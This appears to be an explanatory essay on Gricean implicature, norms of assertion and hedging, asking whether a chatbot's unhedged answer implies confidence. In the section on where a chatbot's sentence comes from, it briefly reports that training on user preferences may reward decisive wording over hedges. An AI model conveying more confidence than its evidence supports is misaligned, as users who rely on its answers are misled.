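# What unhedged AI statements imply: conversational implicature, norms of assertion and the confidence readers infer

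## What are implicature and norms of assertion, and why bring them to a chatbot's answer?

An unhedged statement is a declarative sentence offered as an answer without any words marking uncertainty, such as "The last ferry leaves at 21:40" rather than "I think the last ferry leaves at 21:40." People who hear the first version usually take the speaker to be sure of the time, although the sentence is only about the ferry. Philosophers of language have two main tools for explaining this inference. A conversational implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the hearer works out by assuming that the speaker is cooperative. A norm of assertion is a rule about what position a speaker must be in to state something properly. Both tools come from the study of human conversation, and it is not obvious that either fits a chatbot.

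Suppose a visitor to an island asks a chatbot when the last ferry leaves, and it replies, "The last ferry leaves at 21:40." The chatbot has answered from its training without looking up the current timetable, and it is often wrong on questions like this, about small harbours and seasonal schedules. Nothing in the reply shows this, so the visitor relies on it. Travel Weekly's *The limits of artificial intelligence in travel planning* reports a similar real case, in which ChatGPT misread a bus schedule and left Jay Stevens, of the tour operator Wayfairer, stranded on a ski trip in Japan.

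### Accuracy, model confidence and wording

It is tempting to call the ferry answer "overconfident" and leave it there, but the word runs together three things that can vary separately.

One is how often such answers are right. Suppose someone checks a hundred of the chatbot's ferry times against the printed timetables and finds that 60 match. That figure describes a batch of answers, and nobody can calculate it without the timetables.

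Another is model confidence, the probability of being correct that a researcher can infer from the model's own outputs or internal scores. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) estimates it by asking the same question many times and checking whether the answers agree. If the chatbot answers 21:40 in 97 of 100 runs, its confidence is high. If it answers 21:40 in only 58 and the rest range from 20:55 to 22:15, its confidence is much lower. This method doesn't check the answers against the current timetable, so a model that learned last summer's schedule thoroughly may answer 21:40 every time and still be wrong.

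An answer's wording also conveys a degree of confidence to the reader. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call this linguistic uncertainty and distinguish it from intrinsic uncertainty, the model's tendency to give conflicting answers when asked again. They call a model faithful when the two match, whether or not the answer is true. The chatbot with last summer's schedule would be faithful but mistaken when it states 21:40 without a hedge. The chatbot whose answers vary would be unfaithful if it stated 21:40 in the same words, even on evenings when the ferry does leave then.

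Yona and her co-authors point out that a system would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.6 and was right 60% of the time. Its scores would still be useless to the visitor, because they wouldn't show whether the answer about this ferry was right. So even well-calibrated scores may fail to identify the wrong answers, and they may not influence the system's wording at all.

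### Grice's cooperative principle

The British philosopher Paul Grice developed most of the account of how listeners infer unspoken information from words, which he set out in lectures at Harvard in 1967. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, observes that talk is normally a joint effort with a shared purpose, even if a vague one. According to his cooperative principle, each participant should contribute what that purpose requires at that stage of the exchange. He divides the more specific rules under this principle, which he calls maxims, into four groups.

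Under Grice's maxim of Quantity, speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. Under Quality, they should try to say what is true, which Grice splits into two rules: do not say what you believe to be false, and do not say what you lack adequate evidence for. Under Relation, they should be relevant, and under Manner, they should avoid obscurity and ambiguity and be brief and orderly. A harbour office clerk who answers the visitor's question well will follow all four maxims without thinking about it. She gives the departure time and leaves out the ship's tonnage, she has some reason to believe the time she gives, and she uses words the visitor can follow.

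Grice saw the maxims as expectations we have of anyone we cooperate with, in conversation or otherwise, rather than as rules of etiquette. If I am mending a car and need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, not two or six. If I am baking and ask for sugar, I don't expect salt. Some maxims matter more than others: a long-winded speaker earns milder criticism than one who says something he believes false. Grice even wondered whether the rule against saying what one believes false belonged on the list at all, since the other maxims seem to apply only once hearers assume that speakers are following it.

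Hearers use the maxims to fill in what a speaker has left out. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open. But his answer would be irrelevant if he thought it was shut, so the driver can infer that the passer-by thinks it is, or at least may be, open.

The maxims can also conflict. Someone planning a trip to France is asked where a friend lives and answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less than the questioner needs. Grice explains that the speaker could not have named a town without saying something he lacked adequate evidence for, so the hearer infers that he does not know which town it is. In the same way, a harbour clerk who answers "some time after nine" implies that she does not know the exact time.

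### From "some" to "not all"

The most thoroughly studied implicature hangs on the word "some". A person who says "Some of the cookies have disappeared" normally conveys that not all of them have. The words themselves don't require this, since the sentence is still true if every cookie is gone. Spychalska, Reimer and colleagues (2021), in *The Cost of the Epistemic Step*, set out the reasoning that the tradition following Grice attributes to the hearer. With two assumptions made explicit, it runs like this:

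1. The speaker said "some".
2. She is cooperative, and so is following the maxim of Quantity.
3. If she had believed that all the cookies had disappeared, she would have said "all", which is more informative and no harder to say.
4. So she does not believe that all of them have disappeared.
5. She knows the facts, or at least has a view on them: she believes either that all the cookies have disappeared or that not all have.
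6. So she believes that not all of them have disappeared.

Here $p$ stands for "all the cookies have disappeared" and $B_S$ for "the speaker believes that". Step 4 is then $\neg B_S(p)$, and step 6 is $B_S(\neg p)$. The two are easy to confuse, but someone who has never looked in the tin satisfies only step 4. Step 6 follows from step 4 once we add step 5, $B_S(p) \lor B_S(\neg p)$, which linguists call the competence assumption.

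The derivation needs both assumptions. Without cooperation, it stops at step 2. A child who ate the cookies and wants to play it down may say "some" while knowing that the tin is empty. Grice also allows for speakers who openly opt out, with a remark such as "my lips are sealed", and the hearer has no reason to expect full information from them. If the hearer can't assume that the speaker knows the relevant facts, the derivation stops at step 4. Spychalska and her co-authors describe a game with six cards, four of them face up and all hearts, the other two face down. A player who sees only this can appropriately say "Some of the cards are hearts", but a hearer would be wrong to conclude that she believes some of the cards are not hearts. John Stuart Mill made the same point in 1867, a century before Grice's lectures. In a passage that *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes, he says that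 the inference from "I saw some of your children today" to "not all" presupposes that the speaker must have known whether the ones he saw were all of them.

An implicature of this kind can be cancelled, meaning that words or context can remove it without contradicting what was said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives an example of cancelling in words: "Some athletes smoke. Indeed, all do." Context cancels the implicature when everyone can see that the speaker doesn't know about the rest, as with the face-down cards. The literal content of a sentence can't be cancelled. *Context-Sensitivity and Individual Differences in the Derivation of Scalar Implicature* contrasts "Some of the students are hardworking. In fact, all of them are", which is fine, with the same opening followed by "In fact, none of them are", which contradicts itself. The same test applies to the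 ferry answer. If the speaker's confidence is an implicature of "The last ferry leaves at 21:40", there should be some way to disclaim it without taking back the statement.

The six steps are less mechanical than they look, because hearers seem to know beforehand which alternative matters. "Several" is also more informative than "some", so the same reasoning should lead hearers to conclude that a person who says "some" believes it was not several, but they almost never do. A rival school of linguists places "not all" in the grammar of the sentence, as the effect of a silent element that behaves like "only", which leaves much less for the hearer to reason out. Anyone who uses this sort of reasoning to explain why readers hear confidence in an unhedged statement also has to say which other sentence they think the speaker would have used if unsure, and why they think so.

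### Assertions, hedges and norms

An assertion is the speech act of presenting a claim as true. A clerk makes one when she answers, "The last ferry leaves at 21:40." If she says, "If the last ferry leaves at 21:40, you have time for dessert," she uses the same words but does not assert them, because she leaves the departure time open. Assertion therefore depends on what a speaker does with a sentence as well as on the sentence itself, which makes the concept awkward to apply to a machine. Accounts differ on what else an assertion requires.

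A hedge is an expression, such as "I think", "probably" or "might", that signals less than full confidence in a claim. Hedges vary in strength. The scoring instructions in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rank "almost certain" as more assertive than "very good chance", and "probably not" as more assertive than "unlikely". "The last ferry probably leaves at 21:40" gives the visitor the same time as the unhedged version and a reason to check it.

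Norms of assertion are rules that apply to the speaker. The philosopher Timothy Williamson shaped the current debate in the 1990s by proposing that a single rule governs assertion: one must assert something only if it has a certain property. Philosophers have since argued largely over which property. Williamson's answer is that the speaker knows the thing to be true, so the clerk may properly state the ferry time only if she knows it. Others have proposed truth, belief or justification instead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* sets out. Someone who breaks the norm has still made an assertion, so the visitor is entitled to complain if the clerk makes up a departure time.

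Grice's rule against saying what one lacks adequate evidence for resembles a norm of assertion, but it is supposed to have a different source. Grice's maxims express what people expect of one another in any shared task, such as baking a cake, whereas a norm of Williamson's kind applies only to assertion and helps to define it. Applying Grice's account to a chatbot therefore raises the question of whether readers can count on any cooperation, and applying Williamson's raises the question of whether the chatbot asserts anything.

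### Where a chatbot's sentence comes from

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, writes an answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far, and adds one. Its developers first train it to predict text, much of it written by people, and then train it further towards answers that people rate as good. This procedure does not require the system to compare "21:40" with "probably 21:40" and choose between them according to its model confidence.

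As Grice imagines her, the clerk drops "I think" because she has just looked at the timetable. A chatbot may leave out a hedge for reasons unrelated to any evidence about the ferries, and Yona and colleagues mention several. Models learn from authoritative internet text, which rarely expresses doubt. Later training tends to degrade the uncertainty information that a model had before it. Users may also prefer decisive answers, which training on their preferences would then reward. A hedge can be just as uninformative as a missing one if a model has merely learned to add it whenever a question mentions something obscure.

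A missing hedge may still reflect how uncertain the model is. Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, warns against inferring a system's abilities from its training objective alone, because a model trained only to continue text might develop intermediate goals, such as working out what a writer meant. Only measurement can show how closely a given model's wording follows its confidence.

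Grice is relevant here because of what readers infer from a chatbot's answer. Bonard begins with ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and returned stock replies, so the word "mother" might bring up "Tell me more about your family". Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. ELIZA mostly asked questions and rephrased the user's words, whereas current chatbots also state facts such as departure times. A reader who treats the ferry answer like the clerk's will assume that the chatbot has checked the timetable.

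When a person states something without hedging, is the listener entitled to infer that the speaker is sure? Do readers draw the same inference when the statement comes from a machine? If they do, what happens when the machine has no matching confidence?

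## Does stating something without a hedge imply that the speaker is confident?

A harbour clerk tells a visitor, "The last ferry leaves at 21:40," and he comes away believing that she is sure. He could have reached that belief in three ways. He might rely on Grice's maxim of Quality, which requires speakers to have adequate evidence for what they say. He might reason from the maxim of Quantity that an unsure clerk would have added "probably". Or he might be responding to a default among English speakers, for whom stating something without a hedge signals that they know it to be true. These explanations can all hold at once, but they differ in what they require of the clerk.

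### The route through Quality

The derivation from Quality is short:

1. The clerk said that the last ferry leaves at 21:40.
2. She is cooperative, and so is following the maxim of Quality.
3. So she does not believe that this is false, and she has adequate evidence for it.
4. People with adequate evidence for something they have said are normally confident of it.
5. So she is confident that the last ferry leaves at 21:40.

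Steps 1 to 3 only apply Grice's rules. Step 4 is the weak point because, as the philosopher Matthew Benton points out in *Gricean Quality*, the rules don't even require belief if read literally. A clerk who had some evidence but was still suspending judgement could state the time without breaking either rule. Benton recommends a more generous reading, on which speakers should state only what they believe to be true and have adequate evidence for.

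That still leaves open how much evidence is adequate. A clerk's glance at last month's ferry timetable might be enough if the visitor asking is only curious, but not if the visitor will be stranded overnight if the time is wrong. Some philosophers accept this and let the standard vary with the needs of the people talking. Benton argues instead that the standard Grice had in mind was knowledge, and cites how people ask questions and decline to answer them. "When does the last ferry leave?" and "Do you know when the last ferry leaves?" are in practice the same request, while someone who says "Do you have any idea when it leaves?" is asking for less. And if the clerk replies "I don't know", people treat her reply as relevant, although her ignorance would be irrelevant if she were free to state things she didn't know.

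Benton also cites Grice's comment that "Somewhere in the South of France" implicates that the speaker does not know which town it is. This is weaker evidence than the questions and refusals. Benton concedes that the example also fits standards weaker than knowledge, and a referee suggested that Grice may have written "does not know" because it was shorter. But the evidence from questions and refusals concerns what hearers expect of a speaker, and they could expect knowledge even if Grice's rules require less.

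Whatever the standard, the visitor can't see whether the clerk has met it. In *De-maxim-izing Quality*, the linguist Christine Gunlogson observes that this sets Quality apart from the other maxims. Anyone can notice that an answer is irrelevant or rambling, but only the speaker knows directly what she believes and why, so an unsupported answer may look just like a supported one. In Gunlogson's variation on the French example, Bob knows only that Corinne lives somewhere in the south of France, but he tells Alice that Corinne lives in Cannes. Gunlogson counts this as uncooperative even if Corinne does live there, because Bob passed off a guess as an answer. By the same standard, a clerk who guessed 21:40 has let the visitor down even if the ferry does leave then.

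Step 2 also requires the visitor to assume that the clerk is being truthful as well as answering the question. In an example from Stokke's *Truthfulness and Gricean Cooperation*, Louise asks Thelma whether she is OK to drive, and Thelma answers that she hasn't been drinking. Louise knows that Thelma has been drinking, but still works out that Thelma means to convey that she is fit to drive. Stokke uses the case to argue against Grice's suggestion that the other maxims operate only if hearers assume that the speaker is being truthful. If Stokke is right, hearers can work out what a liar is trying to convey, because a liar may still be answering the question. But to conclude that a speaker believes what she conveys, they have to assume that she is being truthful.

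### Why Grice denied that speakers implicate belief

On Grice's account, the clerk's belief is not a conversational implicature of her statement, although some linguists call it one. His *Further Notes on Logic and Conversation* (reprinted in 2008) ties conversational implicatures to the assumptions a hearer has to make to keep supposing that the speaker is observing the maxims. In a passage that both Gunlogson and Benton quote, Grice then says that, on his account, a person who says something does not conversationally implicate that he believes it.

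Grice's reason is that he counts only "nontrivially required" assumptions as implicatures. The driver who hears that there is a garage round the corner has to assume that it may be open before he can regard the answer as relevant. The visitor already supposes that the clerk is obeying the rule against saying what she believes false, and for Grice, supposing that she believes what she said adds nothing to that.

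Grice thought ordinary usage supported his view. When a clerk gives the ferry time, we naturally say that she has expressed a belief, or at least purported to, rather than that she has "suggested" or "indicated" that she believes it. She has also committed herself to having that belief, and Grice says this commitment is "bound up, in a special way," with saying it. He doesn't explain there what the special way is, and as Gunlogson remarks, dropping the word "implicature" doesn't solve that problem.

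Grice was discussing belief, but the same reasoning applies to evidence, because supposing that the clerk has adequate evidence is just supposing that she is obeying the other rule under Quality. Confidence goes beyond both belief and adequate evidence, but the visitor doesn't need to assume that the clerk is confident to regard her as cooperative, so confidence isn't an implicature of this kind either. Step 4 is an ordinary generalisation about people, like inferring from the clerk's uniform that she works for the ferry company, and it is only as good as the visitor's experience of similar speakers.

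### The missing "probably"

The maxim of Quantity offers a derivation in which confidence does come out as something like an implicature:

1. The clerk said, "The last ferry leaves at 21:40," without a hedge.
2. She is cooperative, and she realises that the visitor needs to know how far he can rely on the time.
3. If she had thought herself unsure, she would have said so, for instance by adding "probably", which costs her one word.
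4. So she does not think herself unsure.
5. She has a view on the question: she thinks herself either sure or unsure.
6. So she thinks herself sure.

The last three steps follow the pattern of the inference from "some" to "not all" and need the same care, but they depend on what the clerk knows about her own mind rather than what the speaker knows about the cookies. A clerk who has recited 21:40 every evening for years, and has never wondered how good her information is, fits step 4 but not step 6.

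The two inferences also differ in that a person who says "some" has chosen a weaker statement over the more informative "all", while the clerk has chosen a stronger statement over one with "probably". If an unsure clerk followed only the rule to be informative, she would, if anything, be more likely to leave out the hedge. She should include it because of the rule against saying things without adequate evidence. Step 3 therefore depends on Quality, and the route through Quantity isn't independent of the one before it.

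The philosopher Peter van Elswyk, in *Hedging in discourse*, raises a related difficulty for explaining hedges by the maxim of Quantity. Some writers take the maxim to mean that speakers should assert the stronger of two claims, so someone who can say that the monstera wilted shouldn't say that the monstera or the snake plant did. Van Elswyk replies that this concerns which proposition a speaker contributes, whereas a hedge changes how forcefully she contributes it. Hedging also isn't uncooperative, as violating a maxim would be. A clerk who says "I don't know, but it might be 21:40" is more helpful than one who says only "I don't know."

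These points concern hedges that are present, but they also show that a missing hedge needs a different comparison. Suppose we compare the clerk's answer with a longer one: "The last ferry leaves at 21:40, but I'm going from memory." The longer answer adds something the visitor would want to know, so leaving it out seems to be a matter for Quantity after all. Eric Swanson's *Omissive Implicature* (2016) argues that, in some contexts, a speaker who doesn't say something implicates that she lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to say it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places these cases outside Grice's technical definition, which covers only what people express by saying something, but says they have much in common with the implicatures he described.

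The phrase "all things considered" limits what the visitor can conclude. An unsure clerk has a reason to mention her doubts, but she may have better reasons to keep quiet, such as a queue, a manager who dislikes dithering, or a wish not to look new. Her silence about doubts is evidence of confidence only if such reasons rarely stop her from hedging when she is unsure. The strength of that evidence depends on how often she hedges when unsure, and a hearer can calculate it as a probability.

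This derivation is easier in one respect than the one for "some", because the visitor doesn't need to know which alternative is relevant. An unsure clerk might have said "probably", "I think", "you'd better check" or "I don't know", and the visitor only needs to assume that she wouldn't have answered without a hedge.

### Signalling knowledge by default

Van Elswyk's own account leaves out the reasoning about what the speaker might have said instead. According to his positional theory, people who use a declarative sentence signal who takes what epistemic position towards the claim in it, such as knowing it, thinking it or having heard it. The default is the knowledge signal: the speaker knows the claim to be true. A hedge overrides this default and puts a weaker position in its place. Applied to the ferry, the theory gives a third derivation:

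1. The clerk answered with a declarative sentence, "The last ferry leaves at 21:40."
2. By default, a speaker who does this signals that she knows what she has stated.
3. She used no hedge to override the signal.
4. So she has signalled that she knows that the last ferry leaves at 21:40.
5. The visitor has no reason to distrust her, and people who know a thing are normally confident of it.
6. So she is confident.

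Van Elswyk leaves open where the signal comes from. It could be a by-product of a norm that requires speakers to know what they assert, a social or linguistic convention, or the effect of an unspoken "I know" in the grammar of the sentence. The norm would be the least secure explanation, since Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, denies that people require each other to know what they assert.

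The evidence for the signal consists mainly of judgments about what sounds odd. Suppose the clerk says, "The last ferry leaves at 21:40, but I don't know that it does." Such sentences are called Moorean, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, although Benton's *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion* credits MacIver with discussing them first, in 1938. The clerk's sentence could be true, since the ferry may leave at 21:40 whether or not she knows it. It also sounds fine inside a conditional, as in "If the last ferry leaves at 21:40 but I don't know that it does, I may miss it." But as a statement, it sounds as if she has contradicted herself. According to Van Elswyk, this is because she signals in the first half that she knows when the ferry leaves, then denies it in the second. The oddity disappears if she adds "I think", as in "I don't know, but I think the last ferry leaves at 21:40."

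The visitor can reasonably respond to the unhedged statement by asking, "How do you know?", even though the clerk hasn't mentioned knowledge. If she had said, "It leaves at 21:40, I think," the question would be out of place, because she wouldn't have presented herself as knowing. Adding "I think" therefore makes the Moorean sentence acceptable but the challenge inappropriate, and van Elswyk takes both effects to show that a hedge suspends the signal that the speaker knows.

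Benton adds that these challenges vary in strength. "How do you know?" questions the speaker's authority by implication, "Do you really know that?" questions it openly, and "You don't know that!" rejects it. He also shows how a challenge can split a Moorean sentence across several turns of a conversation. A speaker says that it is raining, admits when asked that she doesn't know this, and still insists that it is raining, which leaves her listener no better off than if she had said it all in one sentence.

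Benton uses these data to argue for a knowledge norm, whereas van Elswyk uses them to argue for a signal that may or may not come from such a norm. The data fit both accounts, so they can't show which mechanism is at work. Mandelkern and Dorst dispute whether the data support a link between assertion and knowledge at all.

### Why "I know" does not hedge

"I know" has the same grammatical form as "I think", but "I know that the last ferry leaves at 21:40" is no weaker than the unhedged statement. It may suggest that the clerk is less certain about some other ferry, but not about this one. According to the positional theory, the unhedged statement already signals that the clerk knows, so adding "I know" doesn't override that signal. On this theory, an expression can hedge only if it conveys a position weaker than knowledge.

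Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, found the same boundary in other examples. "Jane left the party, I think" is natural, but "Jane left the party, I know" sounds redundant. A speaker can follow a hedge with "but I don't know", whereas "Jane left the party, perhaps; indeed, I know this" makes the listener wonder why the speaker hedged.

The weaker position can be someone else's. The clerk can hedge by saying, "The harbourmaster says the last ferry leaves at 21:40." She then tells the listener where the claim came from instead of signalling that she knows it, and she doesn't describe her own state of mind. If she says that the harbourmaster knows that it leaves at 21:40, she has not hedged. Nobody can know something false, so she has vouched for the time herself.

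Words such as "think" and "probably" are not always hedges. If a visitor asks a clerk, "When does the last ferry leave?", the reply "I think it leaves at 21:40" is hedged. If he asks, "Do you think the last ferry leaves at 21:40?", the same reply is not hedged, because he asked for her opinion and she stated it. Van Elswyk tests for the difference by putting "I don't know, but" in front of the reply. "I don't know, but I think it leaves at 21:40" works as an answer to the first question but not to the second.

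Whether a phrase like "I think" hedges an answer depends on which part of the sentence answers the question. If a visitor asks a ferry clerk when the boat leaves and she says "I think it leaves at 21:40", the answer is "it leaves at 21:40", and "I think" shows her attitude towards it. If he asks what she thinks, "I think" is part of the answer, and she signals by default that she knows what she thinks. If he asks which ferry the company has cancelled and she says "I think it might be the 21:40", both "I think" and "might" hedge her answer. But if he asks whether the 21:40 might be cancelled and she says "I think it might", only "I think" is a hedge, because "might" is part of what he wanted to know. Anyone who measures hedging by counting such words will therefore misclassify some answers.

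### Can the speaker take the confidence back?

Cancellation offers a test of the three routes. Compare two things the clerk could say:

- "It leaves at 21:40, but I'm not sure."
- "It leaves at 21:40, but I don't believe it."

The remark about not being sure is a little careless, but it still gives the visitor a time and a reason to check it. The remark about not believing it gives him nothing he can use. Gunlogson compares such sentences with ordinary cancellations. A speaker who says that May or Joanna will be there can add "and perhaps both", which cancels the suggestion that only one is coming, but she can't add "and perhaps neither". "The cat is outside, though I don't believe that it is" sounds much more like the "neither" case, while "The cat is outside, though Jack doesn't believe that it is" is fine. Gunlogson suggests that there may be some category besides entailment and implicature,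 and doesn't conclude that a sentence about a cat entails anything about the speaker's beliefs.

Speakers can't cancel the suggestion that they believe what they state, which supports Grice's remark. A speaker can usually withdraw an implicature by denying it, but this shouldn't work for the clerk's belief if that belief isn't an implicature. Benton describes a juror, Martin, who declares that the defendant was innocent, says when asked that he doesn't believe it, and then repeats that the defendant was innocent. His listener, Jane, can't find any interpretation on which he is being helpful.

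Whether the clerk can say she is unsure without contradiction depends on the route. On the Quality route, she can believe what she said and have adequate evidence for it without being sure, so she contradicts nothing by saying she is unsure. She only tells the visitor that the generalisation in step 4 doesn't hold for her this evening. The exception is Benton's reading, on which adequate evidence means enough for knowledge. On that reading, whether she contradicts herself depends on whether a person can know something without being sure of it.

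The Quantity route predicts that the speaker can easily cancel the implication of confidence by adding "but I'm not sure", and she can. The test is less informative than it looks, though, because "but I'm not sure" is itself a hedge. The derivation depends on her not having hedged, so it doesn't apply once she has. The sentence may be acceptable either because she has cancelled an implicature or because she has made a hedged statement with the hedge at the end.

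Cancelling by context avoids this problem. When two of the six cards lie face down, nobody thinks that a player who says "Some of the cards are hearts" is hiding anything or claiming too much. But if the visitor can see that it is the clerk's first day and that she has no timetable, and she still announces that the last ferry leaves at 21:40, he will either assume that she has some source he can't see or think that she shouldn't have spoken so definitely. The context may make him doubt her confidence, but she has still presented herself as confident. This counts in favour of treating the missing hedge as a default signal of confidence rather than as the source of an implicature that disappears when its assumptions fail.

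The late hedge is a problem for the signal theory, though. If "I don't know" clashes with an unhedged statement, "I'm not sure" might be expected to clash too. The nearest case that van Elswyk considers is "I might be wrong about this, but the monstera wilted." Elin McCready treats this as a successful hedge, which listeners understand by interpreting an apparent contradiction charitably. Van Elswyk finds the sentence unacceptable, reports finding no informant who accepts it, and prefers "I might be wrong about this, but I think the monstera wilted." Yet Benton and van Elswyk list "Jane left the party, if I'm not mistaken" among the ordinary hedges. Admitting that one could be wrong can evidently hedge a statement in some forms, and speakers disagree about the others. On this evidence, an unhedged statement strongly implies that the speaker believes it but only weakly implies that the speaker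 is certain, and whether it implies knowledge depends on disputed judgments.

The distinction between expressing and implicating can matter in practice. Gunlogson recounts how a creditor's lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston, during bankruptcy proceedings, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston answered that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it implied that he had never had one himself, which was false. A jury convicted him of perjury, but the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the perjury statute covers what a witness states, not what he implies. Most people would still call his answer deceitful, as Gunlogson does. Similarly, a clerk who was guessing might protest that she never said she was sure, but she would have a harder time claiming that she never said she believed her answer.

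When someone tells a joke or story, listeners don't infer that the speaker believes it, even if the speaker does nothing to cancel that inference. Nobody thinks a person telling a joke about three men on a desert island believes the men exist. Similarly, if a character in a novel says that the last ferry leaves at 21:40, readers can't infer how confident the novelist is about the timetable. Gunlogson calls this suspension and argues that it is possible only for Quality. Listeners still draw their other usual inferences within the story, so "some" still conveys "not all", and a genie who offers three wishes means exactly three.

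### What each route requires of the speaker

A speaker can convey confidence that she doesn't have. A lying clerk signals knowledge as effectively as an honest one, and the visitor relies on her honesty only when he believes the signal. The other two derivations assume honesty from the start, as part of assuming that the speaker is cooperative.

The routes differ in how well the clerk has to know herself. *Norms of Assertion* distinguishes rules that an attentive speaker can always apply to her own case from rules that she may be unable to apply however hard she tries, and it places the requirement of adequate warrant in the second group. For example, a clerk may mistake an expired timetable for a current one, and she can't discover the mistake by introspection. The Quantity route requires only that she notice her own doubts. If she is overconfident but always hedges when she feels unsure,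 the visitor can correctly infer from an unhedged answer that she feels sure, but may still miss the ferry.

Haziza argues in *Assertion, Implicature, and Iterated Knowledge* that people should implicate only what they know. If the same norm applies to assertion, Haziza concludes, the clerk must know that she knows the ferry time in order to state it properly.

| Route | Cooperation | Self-knowledge | Habit of hedging | Shared convention |
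|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Needed: she is truthful and cares about evidence | She can judge whether her evidence is adequate | Not needed: when unsure, she could say "I don't know" or nothing | None beyond the meanings of the words |
| Quantity | Needed: she wants the visitor to know how far to rely on her | She notices when she is unsure | Needed: when unsure, she usually hedges or declines to answer | Both of them recognise hedges |
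| Knowledge signal | Not needed to send the signal, but needed for the visitor to trust it | Not needed to send it, but she must recognise when she doesn't know if it is to be reliable | Not needed to send it, but she must hedge or keep quiet when she doesn't know if it is to be reliable | Needed, unless a norm of assertion or the grammar does the same work |

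## How sure must a speaker be to state something without a hedge?

Suppose the harbour clerk's credence that the last ferry leaves at 21:40 is 90%, meaning that she thinks it 90% likely on her evidence. She remembers the timetable well, but it may have changed. Can she properly tell the visitor, "The last ferry leaves at 21:40", or should she add "probably"? Philosophers who think her unhedged statement must meet some standard disagree about how high it is. Some say that she must know the time, some that she must be certain of it, and others that she only needs good reasons to believe it. On the most permissive view, she could sometimes leave out the hedge even if her credence were 45% or lower.

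### The lottery ticket

Williamson's argument that speakers should assert only what they know relies heavily on lotteries. Suppose a woman holds one of the million tickets in a lottery. After the draw, but before anyone announces the result, a friend tells her, "Your ticket didn't win." He is almost certainly right, but she could fairly complain if she found out that he was only going by the odds. The same would be true with a billion tickets, so it seems that no probability short of 1 is enough. Williamson explains this by saying that the friend doesn't know that the ticket lost, however good his odds.

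So a knowledge standard doesn't correspond to any particular level of confidence. A clerk who has just read 21:40 off the current timetable could be wrong because of a misprint, and misprints are surely more common than winning lottery tickets. Yet most people would say she knows when the ferry leaves. If knowledge is the standard, her statement conveys that she has the right sort of access to the fact, and the visitor has to work out from that how likely she is to be right.

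The usual counterexamples involve speakers who have good evidence but, through bad luck, lack knowledge. Kneer (2018), in *The norm of assertion*, uses a case that goes back to Bertrand Russell. June reads 5:30 off a station clock and is about to tell a friend the time. The clock stopped weeks ago, but by chance it is 5:30. June's belief is true and she has good reason for it, yet most philosophers would deny that she knows the time. They call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who made such cases famous in 1963. In another version it is 4:18, so June's belief is false and she doesn't know the time. She doesn't seem to do anything wrong by saying "5:30" in either version.

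Defenders of the knowledge norm reply that people can break a rule without deserving blame, as when a faulty speedometer leads a driver to speed. Van Elswyk and Benton suggest that the norm may work like the rule about waiting your turn, which people relax for the elderly or for parents boarding a plane with children. They concede that this makes the norm harder to refute with counterexamples, because its defenders can count any acceptable statement made without knowledge as an excused violation.

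### Certainty

The knowledge norm explains why Moorean sentences with "I don't know" sound odd, but not why some people also find it odd to say "The last ferry leaves at 21:40, but I'm not certain that it does." If certainty is the standard, both are odd for the same reason. Jason Stanley defended a norm of this kind in 2008, and Vollet (2020) defends a similar one in *Certainty and Assertion*. Vollet means epistemic certainty, which depends on how well the evidence settles the matter, not on how sure the speaker feels, so a clerk who feels sure because she never doubts anything wouldn't meet this standard.

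Requiring certainty looks too strong for ordinary talk, because people can hardly ever rule out every possible mistake. Vollet credits this worry to Pritchard. Vollet holds that what counts as "certain" depends on context, so a clerk might count as certain in a harbour office but not in court.

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, doubt that appealing to context can save the norm that speakers must be certain of what they assert. In one example, a woman says that her car is around the corner, admits when pressed that she isn't completely certain, and stands by what she said. A defender of the norm could say that the question raised the standard for certainty after she had spoken. But then someone who had said she was sure about something should also be able to answer "Oh, you're certain?" with "No, of course I'm not" without taking back her first remark, and that answer sounds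 as if she has taken it back.

### Good reasons

The justified-belief norm requires only that the speaker have good reasons for believing what she states, whether or not it is true. It fits the natural judgment about June and the stopped clock. It can also explain why people respond to statements by asking "How do you know?" Igor Douven, as Reuter and Brössel (2018) report in *No Knowledge Required*, thinks this is just how English speakers ask for reasons, since people with good reasons usually think they know. If the clerk replies that she has just looked at the timetable, she has given the visitor the reason he asked for.

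The lottery case is the obvious problem for this view. The friend has excellent reasons to think the ticket lost, and his belief is more likely to be true than the clerk's. So anyone who holds this view has to argue that odds alone don't justify the belief, or that something else was wrong with what the friend said.

Jennifer Lackey goes further and drops the requirement of belief. Her best-known example is Stella, a devout creationist who teaches science to nine- and ten-year-olds. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence for evolution is overwhelming, so she teaches evolution although she doesn't believe in it. If Lackey is right that Stella speaks properly, an unhedged statement may imply a good deal about the speaker's evidence without implying anything about her confidence. But the philosopher John Turri tested such stories on ordinary readers. He reports in *Experimental Work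 on the Norms of Assertion* that they agreed speakers like Stella should make these statements, but were just as ready to say that the speakers believe and know what they are stating.

### Stating what is only 55% likely

Mandelkern and Dorst argue that all these standards are too high. They think a speaker can properly state something without knowing it or being sure of it, and sometimes even when it is probably false. Most of their examples come from everyday conversation.

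In one example, John is bringing takeaway for dinner. Liam thinks it 55% likely that he'll bring Indian food, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. When Mark asks what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian. That's his favorite, after all." His answer sounds natural. In another, Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have one each. When asked who she thinks will win, Jill answers, "It'll be Claire", although Claire's chance is one in four. Mandelkern and Dorst expect some readers to accept the first example and resist the second.

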